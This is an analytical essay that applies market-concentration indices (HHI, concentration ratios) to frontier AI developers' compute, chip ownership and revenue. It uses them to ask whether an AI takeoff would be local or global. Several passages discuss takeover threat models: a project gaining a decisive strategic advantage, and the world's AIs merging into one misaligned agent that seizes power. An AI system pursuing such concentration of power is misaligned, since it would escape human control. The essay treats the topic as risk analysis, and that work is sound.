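# Market-concentration indices applied to frontier AI development

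## What concentration indices measure and what a local takeoff is

A concentration index is a single number that describes how unequally firms divide a market. Economists use such indices to compare industries, and competition authorities use them to decide which mergers to examine closely. An index can be calculated for any total that several actors share, so it can also describe frontier AI development, meaning the training of AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. For example, one can use an index to track how unequally computing power, revenue or users are divided among frontier developers from year to year.

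People who study the risks of advanced AI care how many developers matter because they want to know what would happen in a "takeoff", a rapid rise in AI capability. A takeoff is local if one actor far outpaces everyone else and global if many actors advance together. Which kind occurs would strongly affect who ends up with power. Market shares are an obvious place to look for early signs of either kind, since companies and analysts already publish many of them.

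### Shares, ratios and the index

A share is one actor's percentage of a total. To see how each measure works, suppose five developers hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of something, such as chips, sales or users.

The oldest and simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest few actors. The largest developer gives a CR1 of 30 percent, the largest three give a CR3 of 75 percent, and all five give a CR5 of 100 percent. *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* (Adajar, Berndt and Conti, 2019) points out that the ratio needs data only on the biggest firms and the market total, which is an advantage where small firms disclose nothing. Its weaknesses are that the number of firms to count is arbitrary and that the ratio is the same however those firms divide their combined share.

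The combined share of the four largest companies can be the same in two markets that few people would call equally concentrated. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, gives an example. In one market, one company has 50 percent of sales, three have 10 percent each and twenty have 1 percent each, so the four largest hold 80 percent. In the other, the four largest have 20 percent each, which also adds up to 80 percent.

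The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) distinguishes the two markets. It is the sum of the squares of every actor's percentage share, so large shares get extra weight. The market with the dominant company scores 2,820, and the market with four equal leaders scores 1,620, if twenty tiny firms share the rest. The scale runs from near 0, for a great many tiny actors, to 10,000, for one actor that holds everything. Some economists write shares as fractions instead of percentages, which gives a scale from 0 to 1.

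Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of actors, which is the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same HHI. This number is easier to interpret for readers who don't work with the index. An HHI of 2,250, for example, corresponds to about 4.4 equal-sized actors.

| Measure | Calculation | Five-developer example |
|---|---|---|
| CR1 | 30 | 30 percent |
| CR3 | 30 + 25 + 20 | 75 percent |
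| HHI | 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 | 2,250 |
| Effective number | 10,000 ÷ 2,250 | 4.4 |

The five developers are thus about as concentrated as 4.4 equal ones would be. The figure is below 5 because their shares are unequal. Adajar and colleagues give a formula that splits the HHI into two parts. The first is what the index would be if all the actors had equal shares, here 10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000. The second is the sum of the squared differences between each share and the average share. The average is 20 percent, and the differences are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 10 points, so their squares add up to 250. Of the 2,250 points, 2,000 therefore come from there being only five developers and 250 from their inequality. With so few developers, the index is high even when their shares are fairly equal.

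Gaps in the data affect the HHI less when they concern the smallest developers. Suppose a source lists only the three largest developers, with 30, 25 and 20 percent, and groups the remaining 25 percent, the residual, as "others". The three known shares contribute 1,925 points. If the residual consists of many tiny developers, it adds almost nothing. If it is as concentrated as possible without any unlisted developer overtaking the third, it consists of one developer with 20 percent and one with 5, and adds 425 points. The index must therefore lie between 1,925 and 2,350, a range that includes the true value of 2,250. Errors in the largest shares are more serious. Moving ten percentage points from the second developer to the leader, for a split of 40, 15, 20, 15 and 10, raises the index to 2,550.

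Counting two actors as one also raises the index by twice the product of their shares. *Merger Law* (Hovenkamp, 2026) applies this rule to merging firms. If the developers with 15 and 10 percent joined, the HHI would rise by 300 points, again to 2,550. The rule also works for alliances short of a merger, whenever there is reason to count the partners as a single actor.

### Origins and merger thresholds

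Albert Hirschman introduced the measure in 1945, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, to study how concentrated countries' imports and exports were. He was interested in how a large country that dominates a smaller one's trade can turn that dependence into political leverage. He wanted to capture what he called "control by the few", which can arise because shares are unequal or because there are few producers. Existing measures of income inequality did not suit him because they capture only the first cause. The Gini coefficient, for example, gives a market of four equal producers the same score as a market of a hundred equal producers.

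Hirschman took the square root of the sum of squares. Orris Herfindahl used the plain sum five years later, in a 1950 doctoral dissertation on the American steel industry. Adajar and colleagues write that he did not know of Hirschman's work, but Conversable Economist reports that a footnote in the dissertation mentions it. In 1969 Morris Adelman added the effective number, which he called the "numbers equivalent". Ecologists had already been using the same sum to measure diversity, as the probability that two organisms picked at random belong to the same species. In the example, two chips (or dollars, or users) picked at random have a 22.5 percent chance of belonging to the same developer.

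American merger law used cruder concentration ratios before it adopted the HHI. Hovenkamp recounts that the Supreme Court, in the 1963 *Philadelphia National Bank* case, noted that a merger would raise the two-firm ratio from 44 to 59 percent. The Justice Department's first merger guidelines, in 1968, used the four-firm ratio, which the HHI replaced in the early 1980s.

The guidelines label ranges of the index, and those ranges have changed. In the 2010 version, "highly concentrated" began at 2,500. A merger that took a market past that threshold and added more than 200 points was presumed illegal, though the companies could try to rebut the presumption. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the agencies lowered the threshold to 1,800 in 2023. The increase required for the presumption is now 100 points, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*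 (2024). Markets between 1,000 and 1,800 count as moderately concentrated. In effective numbers, the threshold for high concentration went from 4 equal firms to about 5.6. The 2023 change was partly a return to older practice, because the 1982 guidelines also used 1,800.

The 2023 guidelines remained in effect after the change of administration in Washington. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger review with the Justice Department, confirmed this in February 2025. Its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that rewriting the guidelines is slow and expensive and that constant turnover would damage the agencies' credibility. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide updated in July 2026, describes the guidelines as still shaping the agencies' reviews. The threshold in use at the end of 2026 is therefore still 1,800.

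The five-developer example, at 2,250, falls between the two thresholds. An antitrust lawyer would have classed it as less than "highly concentrated" in 2022 but as "highly concentrated" in 2024, even with market shares unchanged. The agencies set these thresholds to catch mergers that might weaken competition, and even for that purpose concentration is not the same as market power. For takeoff, the thresholds are useful only as familiar reference points, because a runaway developer's prospects don't change in any special way when an index passes 1,800.

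### Local and global takeoff

The distinction between local and global takeoff grew out of an argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their long series of blog posts from late 2008 makes up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. They formally debated whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom", but their underlying disagreement was about who would be doing the improving.

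Hanson thought of AI as another Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view, many people invent and refine many technologies, and each technology gives other inventors a new starting point, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. The world changes completely, but nobody can point to a single moment when it happened or a single workshop that caused it.

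Yudkowsky expected something much more sudden. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarizes the picture Yudkowsky shares with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a single project builds a single AI that goes through an intelligence explosion by itself. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which a more capable AI does better AI research, which produces a still more capable AI. The project ends up with a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Kokotajlo says he often hears that this picture is very unrealistic. He thinks a slower takeoff could still give one actor such an advantage.

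The speed of a takeoff is connected to whether it is local. Bostrom's "fast" takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and he believed, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, that so little time to react makes local dynamics relevant. But a takeoff can be both fast and global. If progress speeds up everywhere at once, no project gets the chance to pull ahead, however fast the progress is. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the arguments about AI risk, compares the published views of Yudkowsky, Hanson and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on several questions, including whether AI at or beyond roughly human level will be spread over many comparably powerful systems. Hanson and Christiano think it will be, while Yudkowsky does not. Yet Christiano, like Yudkowsky, expects an intelligence explosion, and Hanson, who does not, still expects an economy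 that doubles in weeks or months.

What would decide it, then? *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* names several technical factors:

- A sudden jump in capability around human level favours a local takeoff, because some project will reach the jump before the others.
- High fixed costs favour it too, because they keep competitors out.
- If AI systems can easily trade what they have learned, or improvements to their code, the leader's advantages are more likely to spread and the takeoff is more likely to be global.

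Of these, only fixed costs are clearly visible in market shares. A field that is very expensive to enter will have few developers and so a high HHI. A jump in capability may not affect the shares at all until it happens, and ease of copying might show up only in how quickly a lead shrinks.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has proposed replacing the fast–slow question with a spectrum from "concentrated" to "distributed" takeoff. The spectrum runs from a takeoff inside one organisation in one country to one that involves many organisations and countries. This is close to the local–global distinction, but it allows for degrees, which suits an index better than a yes-or-no question does. It also considers countries as well as organisations, so the same data can yield two quite different numbers. If the three largest developers in the example were in one country and the other two in another, the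 countries' shares would be 75 and 25 percent, and the HHI would be 6,250 by country, compared with 2,250 by developer.

### Three kinds of AI concentration

Ngo's spectrum does not specify what might be concentrated. In *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, Barnett (2024) replied to Ngo that people often use the word to mean different things, and distinguished three meanings.

Concentration of *development* concerns who makes the most advanced models. Barnett suggests measuring it by the leading developers' shares of computing resources, revenue or research breakthroughs. Concentration of *service provision* concerns who runs the models and offers access to them. If a few developers licensed their models to many hosting companies, development would be concentrated but provision would not. Concentration of *control* concerns who decides what the AI systems do. At one extreme, every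 major system obeys a single government or person. At the other, billions of users each direct the systems they rent, or billions of autonomous AI agents pursue their own aims.

In October 2024, Barnett judged that development was clearly becoming concentrated, that there was moderately strong evidence that service provision was too, and that control looked more diffuse. He thinks the difference matters particularly for the fear that the world's powerful AIs might merge into a single misaligned agent and seize power. That outcome requires concentrated control, so in his view having few developers or hosts does not bring it about as long as users keep directing the systems toward many different ends.

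A commenter on the post disputed that control is a separate matter, arguing that the three kinds form a chain of dependency. The commenter thought that whoever dominates development or service provision could, and probably would, cut off everyone else's access during a takeoff, and asked what would stop someone who has the hardware and the software from controlling the AI.

Barnett answered with an analogy to cloud computing. Amazon hosts many servers and has final control over them in a conflict, but it depends on its customers' payments and could not use all those machines itself. So it rents them out and gives customers wide discretion over what they run. Contracts and law could protect AI users in a similar way, as they protect depositors' money in a bank, and the AIs might also resist a breach. He conceded that control might look decentralised and turn out not to be, for instance if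 a government nationalised the industry. He regards that as a factual mistake, which his categories can describe.

This works as a defence of the categories, but it is much weaker as reassurance about a takeoff. Amazon rents out its servers because it has no better use for all of them. A developer whose models had become very good at AI research might have a better use for every chip it owned, and customers' payments would then restrain it far less than they normally do. The objection was about that situation. Contracts would still bind the developer if courts could enforce them quickly enough.

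### What compute, revenue, users and tokens can measure

The choice of quantity to measure can matter more than the choice of index. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for successive layers of the AI supply chain and found about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, 1,410 for cloud platforms and 8,100 for advanced chip packaging. All three figures describe "the AI industry", and Barnett's scheme helps to identify which of the available figures bear on which question.

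| Quantity | What a large share gives its holder | Kind of concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for training and experiments | Capacity to build the next model | Development |
| Compute owned | Capacity to run models, rent out chips or switch them to research | Service provision, and potentially development |
| Revenue | Paying customers, and money for the next round of chips | Service provision and development |
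| Users and tokens | A large part of everyday AI activity | Service provision |
| Model releases | A visible record of new models | Development |

Tokens are the short pieces of text in which companies count and bill a model's input and output. Barnett lists revenue as a measure of development, but a developer earns revenue most directly by providing a service, and a company that hosts other people's models earns it without developing anything.

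No row of the table measures control. If a billion people each directed an equal part of all AI activity, an HHI of control would be close to zero. If the five developers in the example could take over whatever runs on their own machines, it would be 2,250, and if all five answered to one government, it would be 10,000. The same statistics on users and tokens are compatible with all three values. The right value depends on who is correct in the dispute between Barnett and the commenter, which market data cannot settle in advance.

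Figures are available for development and service provision, so we can ask whether a high or rising index would be evidence that takeoff will be local. The index would rise during a local takeoff. If the leading developer in the example multiplied its computing power by ten while the others stood still, its share would go from 30 to 81 percent and the HHI from 2,250 to about 6,670. If all five multiplied theirs by ten, the index would not change, even though the world might have changed drastically. Using the index to predict a local takeoff is harder. A high or rising index is evidence beforehand only if it is more likely in a world heading for a local takeoff than in one heading for a global takeoff.

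Computing power supports research, which improves models, and better models bring in revenue that buys more computing power. If that loop favours whoever is ahead, a growing share today would be the start of a runaway lead. But Yudkowsky's local takeoff scenario does not need the loop. One project finds the decisive improvement, and the shares may look unremarkable until it does. A global takeoff does not need many small developers either, since a handful of large ones could stay level with one another throughout.

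The index can also rise because a small developer leaves the market, even if the leader gets no further ahead. Suppose the smallest of the five developers exits and the other four divide its 10 percent share equally. The HHI rises from 2,250 to 2,625, but the leader is still five points ahead of the runner-up. Any analysis of real data therefore has to establish whether the index rose because the leader increased its lead or because a small developer left.

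## Computing power used and owned by AI developers

A developer's computing power (compute) limits how many experiments it can run, how large a model it can train and how many customers it can serve. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they have. The most complete public figures are in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

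Epoch AI (2026) measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an Nvidia H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chips also differ in memory, bandwidth and software, so Epoch AI considers the conversions approximate, though most accurate for training.

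| Developer | Median, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Share of the five (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0% |

Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's frontier AI division. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has acquired.

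### From gigawatts and dollars to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total capacity over time. It reported that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from these figures. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia hardware on contracts of several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing for installation time.

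The computing power a megawatt can support depends heavily on the mix of chips. An H100, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s, or about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt. This is why OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled each year while its computing power roughly quadrupled.

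As a check, Epoch AI estimated how many chips OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion would rent at typical prices. The result was 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024 (506,000 against 384,000).

Anthropic has made no such disclosure. Epoch AI's estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and Epoch widens the range because a competitor may be biased. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Data-centre analysis supports a total above a million H100-equivalents. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 at the end of 2025, a Mississippi site probably added 200,000, and Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips. The spending figures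 fit the estimate less well, because Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42 percent of OpenAI's, while its power was about three-quarters of OpenAI's according to the memo. Cheaper chips or a steep increase late in the year could explain the difference.

It is hard to know how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to their AI labs. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were installed and running. Its finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models used 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall. For Meta, it assumes that about half of 1.7 million running H100-equivalents went to the AI lab and the rest to the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch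 AI calls the Meta split "vibe-sy" in its documentation and gives a range from a third to four-fifths.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because nearly all its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Company statements and satellite images indicate 554,000 H100-equivalents there, and rented capacity adds perhaps 60,000. The documentation's median of 635,000 is slightly higher than the launch figure in the table, but using it lowers the HHI by only about 8 points.

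### Five developers or the whole world

The five shares give an HHI of about 2,220, which corresponds to 4.5 equal-sized developers. As in the earlier five-developer example, 2,000 of those points come from the decision to count five developers. This index and the other compute indices below are the author's calculations from published estimates, except where a source is named.

That decision was partly a matter of convenience. Epoch AI says it began with the largest American developers because it knows that industry better, and that the leading Chinese labs would also qualify. Including them would lower the HHI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. If a single Chinese developer used all of that, roughly 0.8 million H100-equivalents,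 the HHI would fall to about 1,870. If many small developers shared it, the HHI would fall to about 1,740, below the American threshold for high concentration.

The other possible denominator is all the AI compute in the world. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Not all of them were running, because chips spend weeks or months in assembly and installation.

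| World total | Assumed delay between sale and use | Combined share of the five | HHI (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | none | 31% | 210 |
| 16 million | one quarter | 38% | 325 |
| 12 million | two quarters | 51% | 580 |

These values are lower bounds because they leave the residual unsquared, as Akimitsu does. With a total of 16 million, the upper bound is about 970, assuming no unlisted user had more than OpenAI.

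The world index equals the five-developer index multiplied by the square of the five's combined share, here 2,220 × 0.383², or 325. It is low mostly because so much AI compute is used outside these five developers, so it doesn't show that frontier development is competitive. Josh You thinks the other compute probably goes to smaller language-model developers, open-weight models (whose files anyone can download), image and audio generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems.

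The five developers' combined compute is the better denominator for judging whether one of them is pulling away from the others, because the world total includes chips used for systems such as Instagram's recommender, which will not overtake OpenAI. But the world total matters for what a leader could do next, because it determines how much compute is left to buy and how the leader would compare with everyone else combined. A decisive strategic advantage is an advantage over the whole world, and OpenAI had 28 percent of the five developers' compute but only 11 percent of the world's.

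The two indices can also move differently, as they did in 2025. The documentation's medians for the end of 2024 are 420,000 for DeepMind, 384,000 for OpenAI, 248,000 for Meta, 209,000 for Anthropic and 203,000 for xAI. They give an HHI of about 2,190, almost the same as a year later. But over that year the five developers' combined compute grew more than fourfold, while the world's stock roughly tripled. Their share of all chips sold rose from about 22 to 31 percent, and the HHI against that total doubled, from about 105 to 210. The 2024 medians are rough (DeepMind's could be anywhere from 214,000 to 775,000), so the stability of the first index may be partly luck. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if the five developers grew at similar rates to each other and faster than the rest of the world.

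### Whether OpenAI was really ahead

OpenAI's median is 10 percent above DeepMind's, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the chance that DeepMind had more compute is nearly 40 percent (author's calculation). Epoch AI says only that OpenAI "may have had a narrow lead".

Anthropic's range overlaps OpenAI's too, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was almost certainly well behind at that date, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50 percent more money during the year. It also thinks Meta was probably not the leader.

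The HHI is much less sensitive to this uncertainty than the ranking is. If OpenAI and DeepMind swapped places, the index would not change, because it doesn't take account of who holds which share. If DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four developers were at the bottom of theirs, DeepMind would have 44 percent of the total and the index would be about 2,810, but that combination is very unlikely. We can be fairly confident that no developer had more than half of the frontier's compute at the end of 2025, though we can't be at all confident about which one had the most.

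The estimates also depend on which compute is counted as a developer's. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own machines for their own customers. The estimates include this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, and it makes up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total. They exclude the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, because OpenAI did not pay for it. Including it could add up to 25 percent to OpenAI's figure and raise the HHI to about 2,330. For analyzing takeoff, it seems better to exclude such compute for both companies, because a developer can't switch machines to research if it doesn't control their operation.

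### Owners and tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. An index of ownership therefore covers a different set of companies, mainly "hyperscalers", which have the largest data-centre fleets. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All but Meta are major cloud companies that rent computing power to others. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported the approximate holdings behind the 71 percent figure.

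| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million | Squared share (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 | 5% | 25 |
| Total | 14.25 | 71% | 1,240 |

An HHI of 1,240 is equivalent to about eight equal owners. The residual could add at most 140 points if no other owner is larger than Oracle. Akimitsu found a similar HHI of 1,410 for cloud platforms, but used revenue as a proxy for installed capacity.

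The estimates behind the table are indirect. Nvidia has said that the hyperscalers, or the large cloud companies among them, account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, and assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to Google and Amazon. Errors in the total also affect measured concentration. The Network World article put the hyperscalers' share at "more than 60%". Five days later, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips that had inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. With the uncorrected total, the same holdings would give an HHI of about 1,120.

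Renting can change who uses compute without changing who owns it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 280,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceX's own AI lab had been using. SpaceX kept perhaps 1.1 million H100-equivalents for the lab, SpaceXAI, and has since agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google and a smaller amount to the start-up Reflection AI. If Anthropic had taken over the use of Colossus 1 in December 2025, its share of the compute used by the five developers would have risen from 19 to 24 percent, and SpaceXAI's would have fallen from 10 to 5 percent. The HHI of use would have risen by almost 130 points, while the HHI of ownership would not have changed.

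Whether using or owning compute matters more depends on how long a takeoff lasts. Large cloud contracts commonly run for about five years. In a takeoff of weeks or months, developers renting chips would keep access to them, provided the owners honoured the contracts. Over several years, owners could decline to renew, or keep new chips for their own labs. Google is in the strongest position because it owns more compute than anyone else, has a frontier lab, and rents chips to one of that lab's main rivals.

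Concentration is far higher among the companies that supply the chips. Akimitsu gives an HHI of 8,100 for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and logic into a working AI chip, which reflects the 90 percent share of the Taiwanese company TSMC. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms make, scores 4,174. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced circuits, score 10,000 because the Dutch company ASML makes them all. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives a figure of only 0.054 for AI compute and hardware, or 540 on the scale to 10,000, but it counts business ties among 740 companies, so a tie with a small reseller can weigh as much as one with TSMC. Unlike that figure, Akimitsu's show where a supplier could halt every developer's expansion. They don't by themselves point toward a local takeoff, because a monopolist that sells to every developer gives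 none of them an advantage unless it, or a government with power over it, starts to choose among them.

### Training, research and inference

The compute totals combine research, training and inference. Research consists of experiments that show which methods are worth applying at full scale. Training, in the narrow sense, is the final run that produces a model for release. Inference is running models for customers. In a takeoff driven by AI research, the research and training shares would be the most useful to know, but outsiders don't know them for most developers.

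Partial evidence suggests that AI developers rank differently by research compute than by total compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, which leaves around 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, so it may have had 600,000 or more. For DeepMind, Epoch AI looks at "Alphabet-level activities", an item in Alphabet's accounts that came to almost $17 billion in 2025 and consists mostly of shared AI research. Google pays much less per chip than OpenAI because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. This evidence, which Epoch AI calls weak, suggests DeepMind had about a million H100-equivalents for R&D. DeepMind may well have had more research compute than OpenAI despite having less compute in total.

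There is no comparable breakdown for Meta or SpaceXAI. When Epoch AI tried to separate R&D compute from other spending at notable AI companies, it found enough data only for Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

An index of training compute alone would be even harder to calculate. Developers of closed models have published little about their training runs since early 2025, and cluster size is a poor substitute. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its Llama 4 models, but the largest Llama 4 run it disclosed used 32,000. Timing is also a problem, because a final run uses only part of a developer's chips for a limited time. A December snapshot could fall while one company was in the middle of a run and another was between runs, and the index would then show a gap that had closed by March.

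Total use is better than any such breakdown for showing the most compute each developer could quickly devote to research, because a developer can move the chips it controls from customers to research. At the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI could roughly have doubled its R&D compute by shutting down its products, though it would have lost nearly all its revenue. The index of 2,220 describes how unequal these upper limits were.

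### How quickly the leaders' share could grow

Josh You expects OpenAI and Anthropic to use a growing share of the world's compute. He estimates that they had 15 to 20 percent of the compute running at the end of 2025. In an illustration he calls naïve, he assumes that they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI had been doing, while the world's stock triples.

The two companies' combined share then grows by a third each year, from 20 percent to 27 percent after one year, 36 after two, 47 after three and 84 after five. It doubles about every 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3)). If the two companies stay equal in size, their contribution to the world HHI rises from 200 points to 800 when their share doubles, and to 3,200 when it doubles again (author's calculation).

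The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year until December 2027. At that rate, leaders who kept quadrupling their compute each year would double their share in 1.2 years. If their growth slowed to threefold a year and the world's compute also tripled, their share would not rise.

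The process also has a limit, because in the illustration the two companies would need more than the whole world's compute before the end of the sixth year. Epoch AI points out that long-term contracts already commit much of the remaining capacity, though a leader can sometimes buy out the existing user, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Once the spare capacity is gone, the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as the world builds data centres. Sustaining fourfold growth from then on would require annual investment, which was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026, to more than double every year. Josh You thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

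Here the HHI could mislead anyone using it to look for a local takeoff. It would climb steeply for five years, past every threshold in the merger guidelines, as the two leaders pulled away from everyone else. But the gap between the two leaders would be the same at the end as at the start.

Spending in 2026 suggests that the gap in computing power between OpenAI and Anthropic is narrowing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during the year, about three times its 2025 total. Anthropic's figures come from the filings for its stock-market listing. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third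 quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

In 2025 Anthropic spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent about 80 percent of the quarterly average that Brockman's figure implies for OpenAI. The HHI of spending for the two companies alone therefore fell from about 5,850 to 5,060, where 5,000 means equal spending (author's calculation). The 80 percent figure somewhat overstates Anthropic's relative spending if OpenAI's spending was still rising and its third quarter was above average.

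Spending also overstates how many chips Anthropic gained. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that short-term compute made up $5 billion of the quarter's costs, and customers who commit for several years usually pay less per chip. Rental prices had also risen by about 30 percent by May. The filing lists a further $895.4 billion in compute commitments, which reflect Anthropic's plans more than its present capacity.

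Even the December 2025 shares are quickly going out of date. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire capacity in December 2025. Some will go to DeepMind and some to Google's cloud customers. Until someone estimates that split, and the corresponding one at Meta, it will be unclear whether the five-developer index rose or fell in 2026.

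## Revenue from AI models

Competition authorities apply the HHI mostly to shares of sales, so revenue best fits the index's usual purpose. Economic theory also gives the HHI a precise meaning when it is calculated from sales rather than chips or users, as a measure of how far firms can raise prices above costs.

### The Cournot result

The theory goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician who in 1838 described firms that sell an identical product and compete by choosing how much of it to produce. Their total output determines the price. Four steps lead from there to the HHI:

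1. A firm that sells one more unit receives the price, P, but also pushes the price down by a small amount, d, on the q units it was already selling. Its extra revenue is P − dq.
2. The firm expands until its extra revenue equals c, the cost of one more unit. At that point P − c = dq. Dividing by the price gives the firm's markup as a fraction of the price: (P − c)/P = dq/P.
3. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which total sales, Q, rise when the price falls by 1 percent. In symbols, e = P/(dQ). Substituting this into the markup gives (q/Q)/e, or s/e, where s is the firm's market share as a fraction. Larger firms have larger markups.
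4. To get the average markup, multiply each firm's markup by its share and add up the results. Each firm contributes s²/e, so the average is the sum of the squared shares divided by e. That is the HHI, on the scale from 0 to 1, divided by the elasticity of demand.

The market of five developers in the earlier example had an HHI of 2,250, or 0.225. If the elasticity of demand were 1.5, the average markup would be 15 percent of the price. The largest developer, with a 30 percent share, would have a markup of 20 percent, and the smallest would have a markup of about 7 percent.

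The result requires that all firms sell the same thing at the same price and that each treats its rivals' output as fixed. AI models do not meet the first condition. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of token pricing, lists March 2026 prices ranging from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, it charged $0.55 per million, while OpenAI charged $15 for its reasoning model, o1.

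The Cournot model also assumes that firms choose quantities. If two firms with identical products and equal costs compete on price instead, each undercuts the other until the price equals the cost. The markup is then zero, although the HHI is at least 5,000. OpenAI and Anthropic compete on price. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) describes a series of price cuts by OpenAI and discounts from Anthropic in response. But David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms which first commit to a capacity and then compete on price can reach the Cournot outcome. AI developers sign contracts for computing capacity years ahead, so the model may be a fair approximation when chips are scarce.

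Even where the formula holds, it covers only the margin on each unit sold, not what the product can do. A monopolist in table salt would have an HHI of 10,000 and could charge high prices, but it would have no decisive strategic advantage. In Cournot's model, firms with lower costs become larger, so a high index may only mean that the leader is efficient.

### The change of leader in 2026

Most revenue figures for AI companies are run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic at about $9 billion at the start of 2026 and Anthropic and OpenAI together at $30 billion, which leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI. By August, Anthropic had about $65 billion and OpenAI just over $40 billion.

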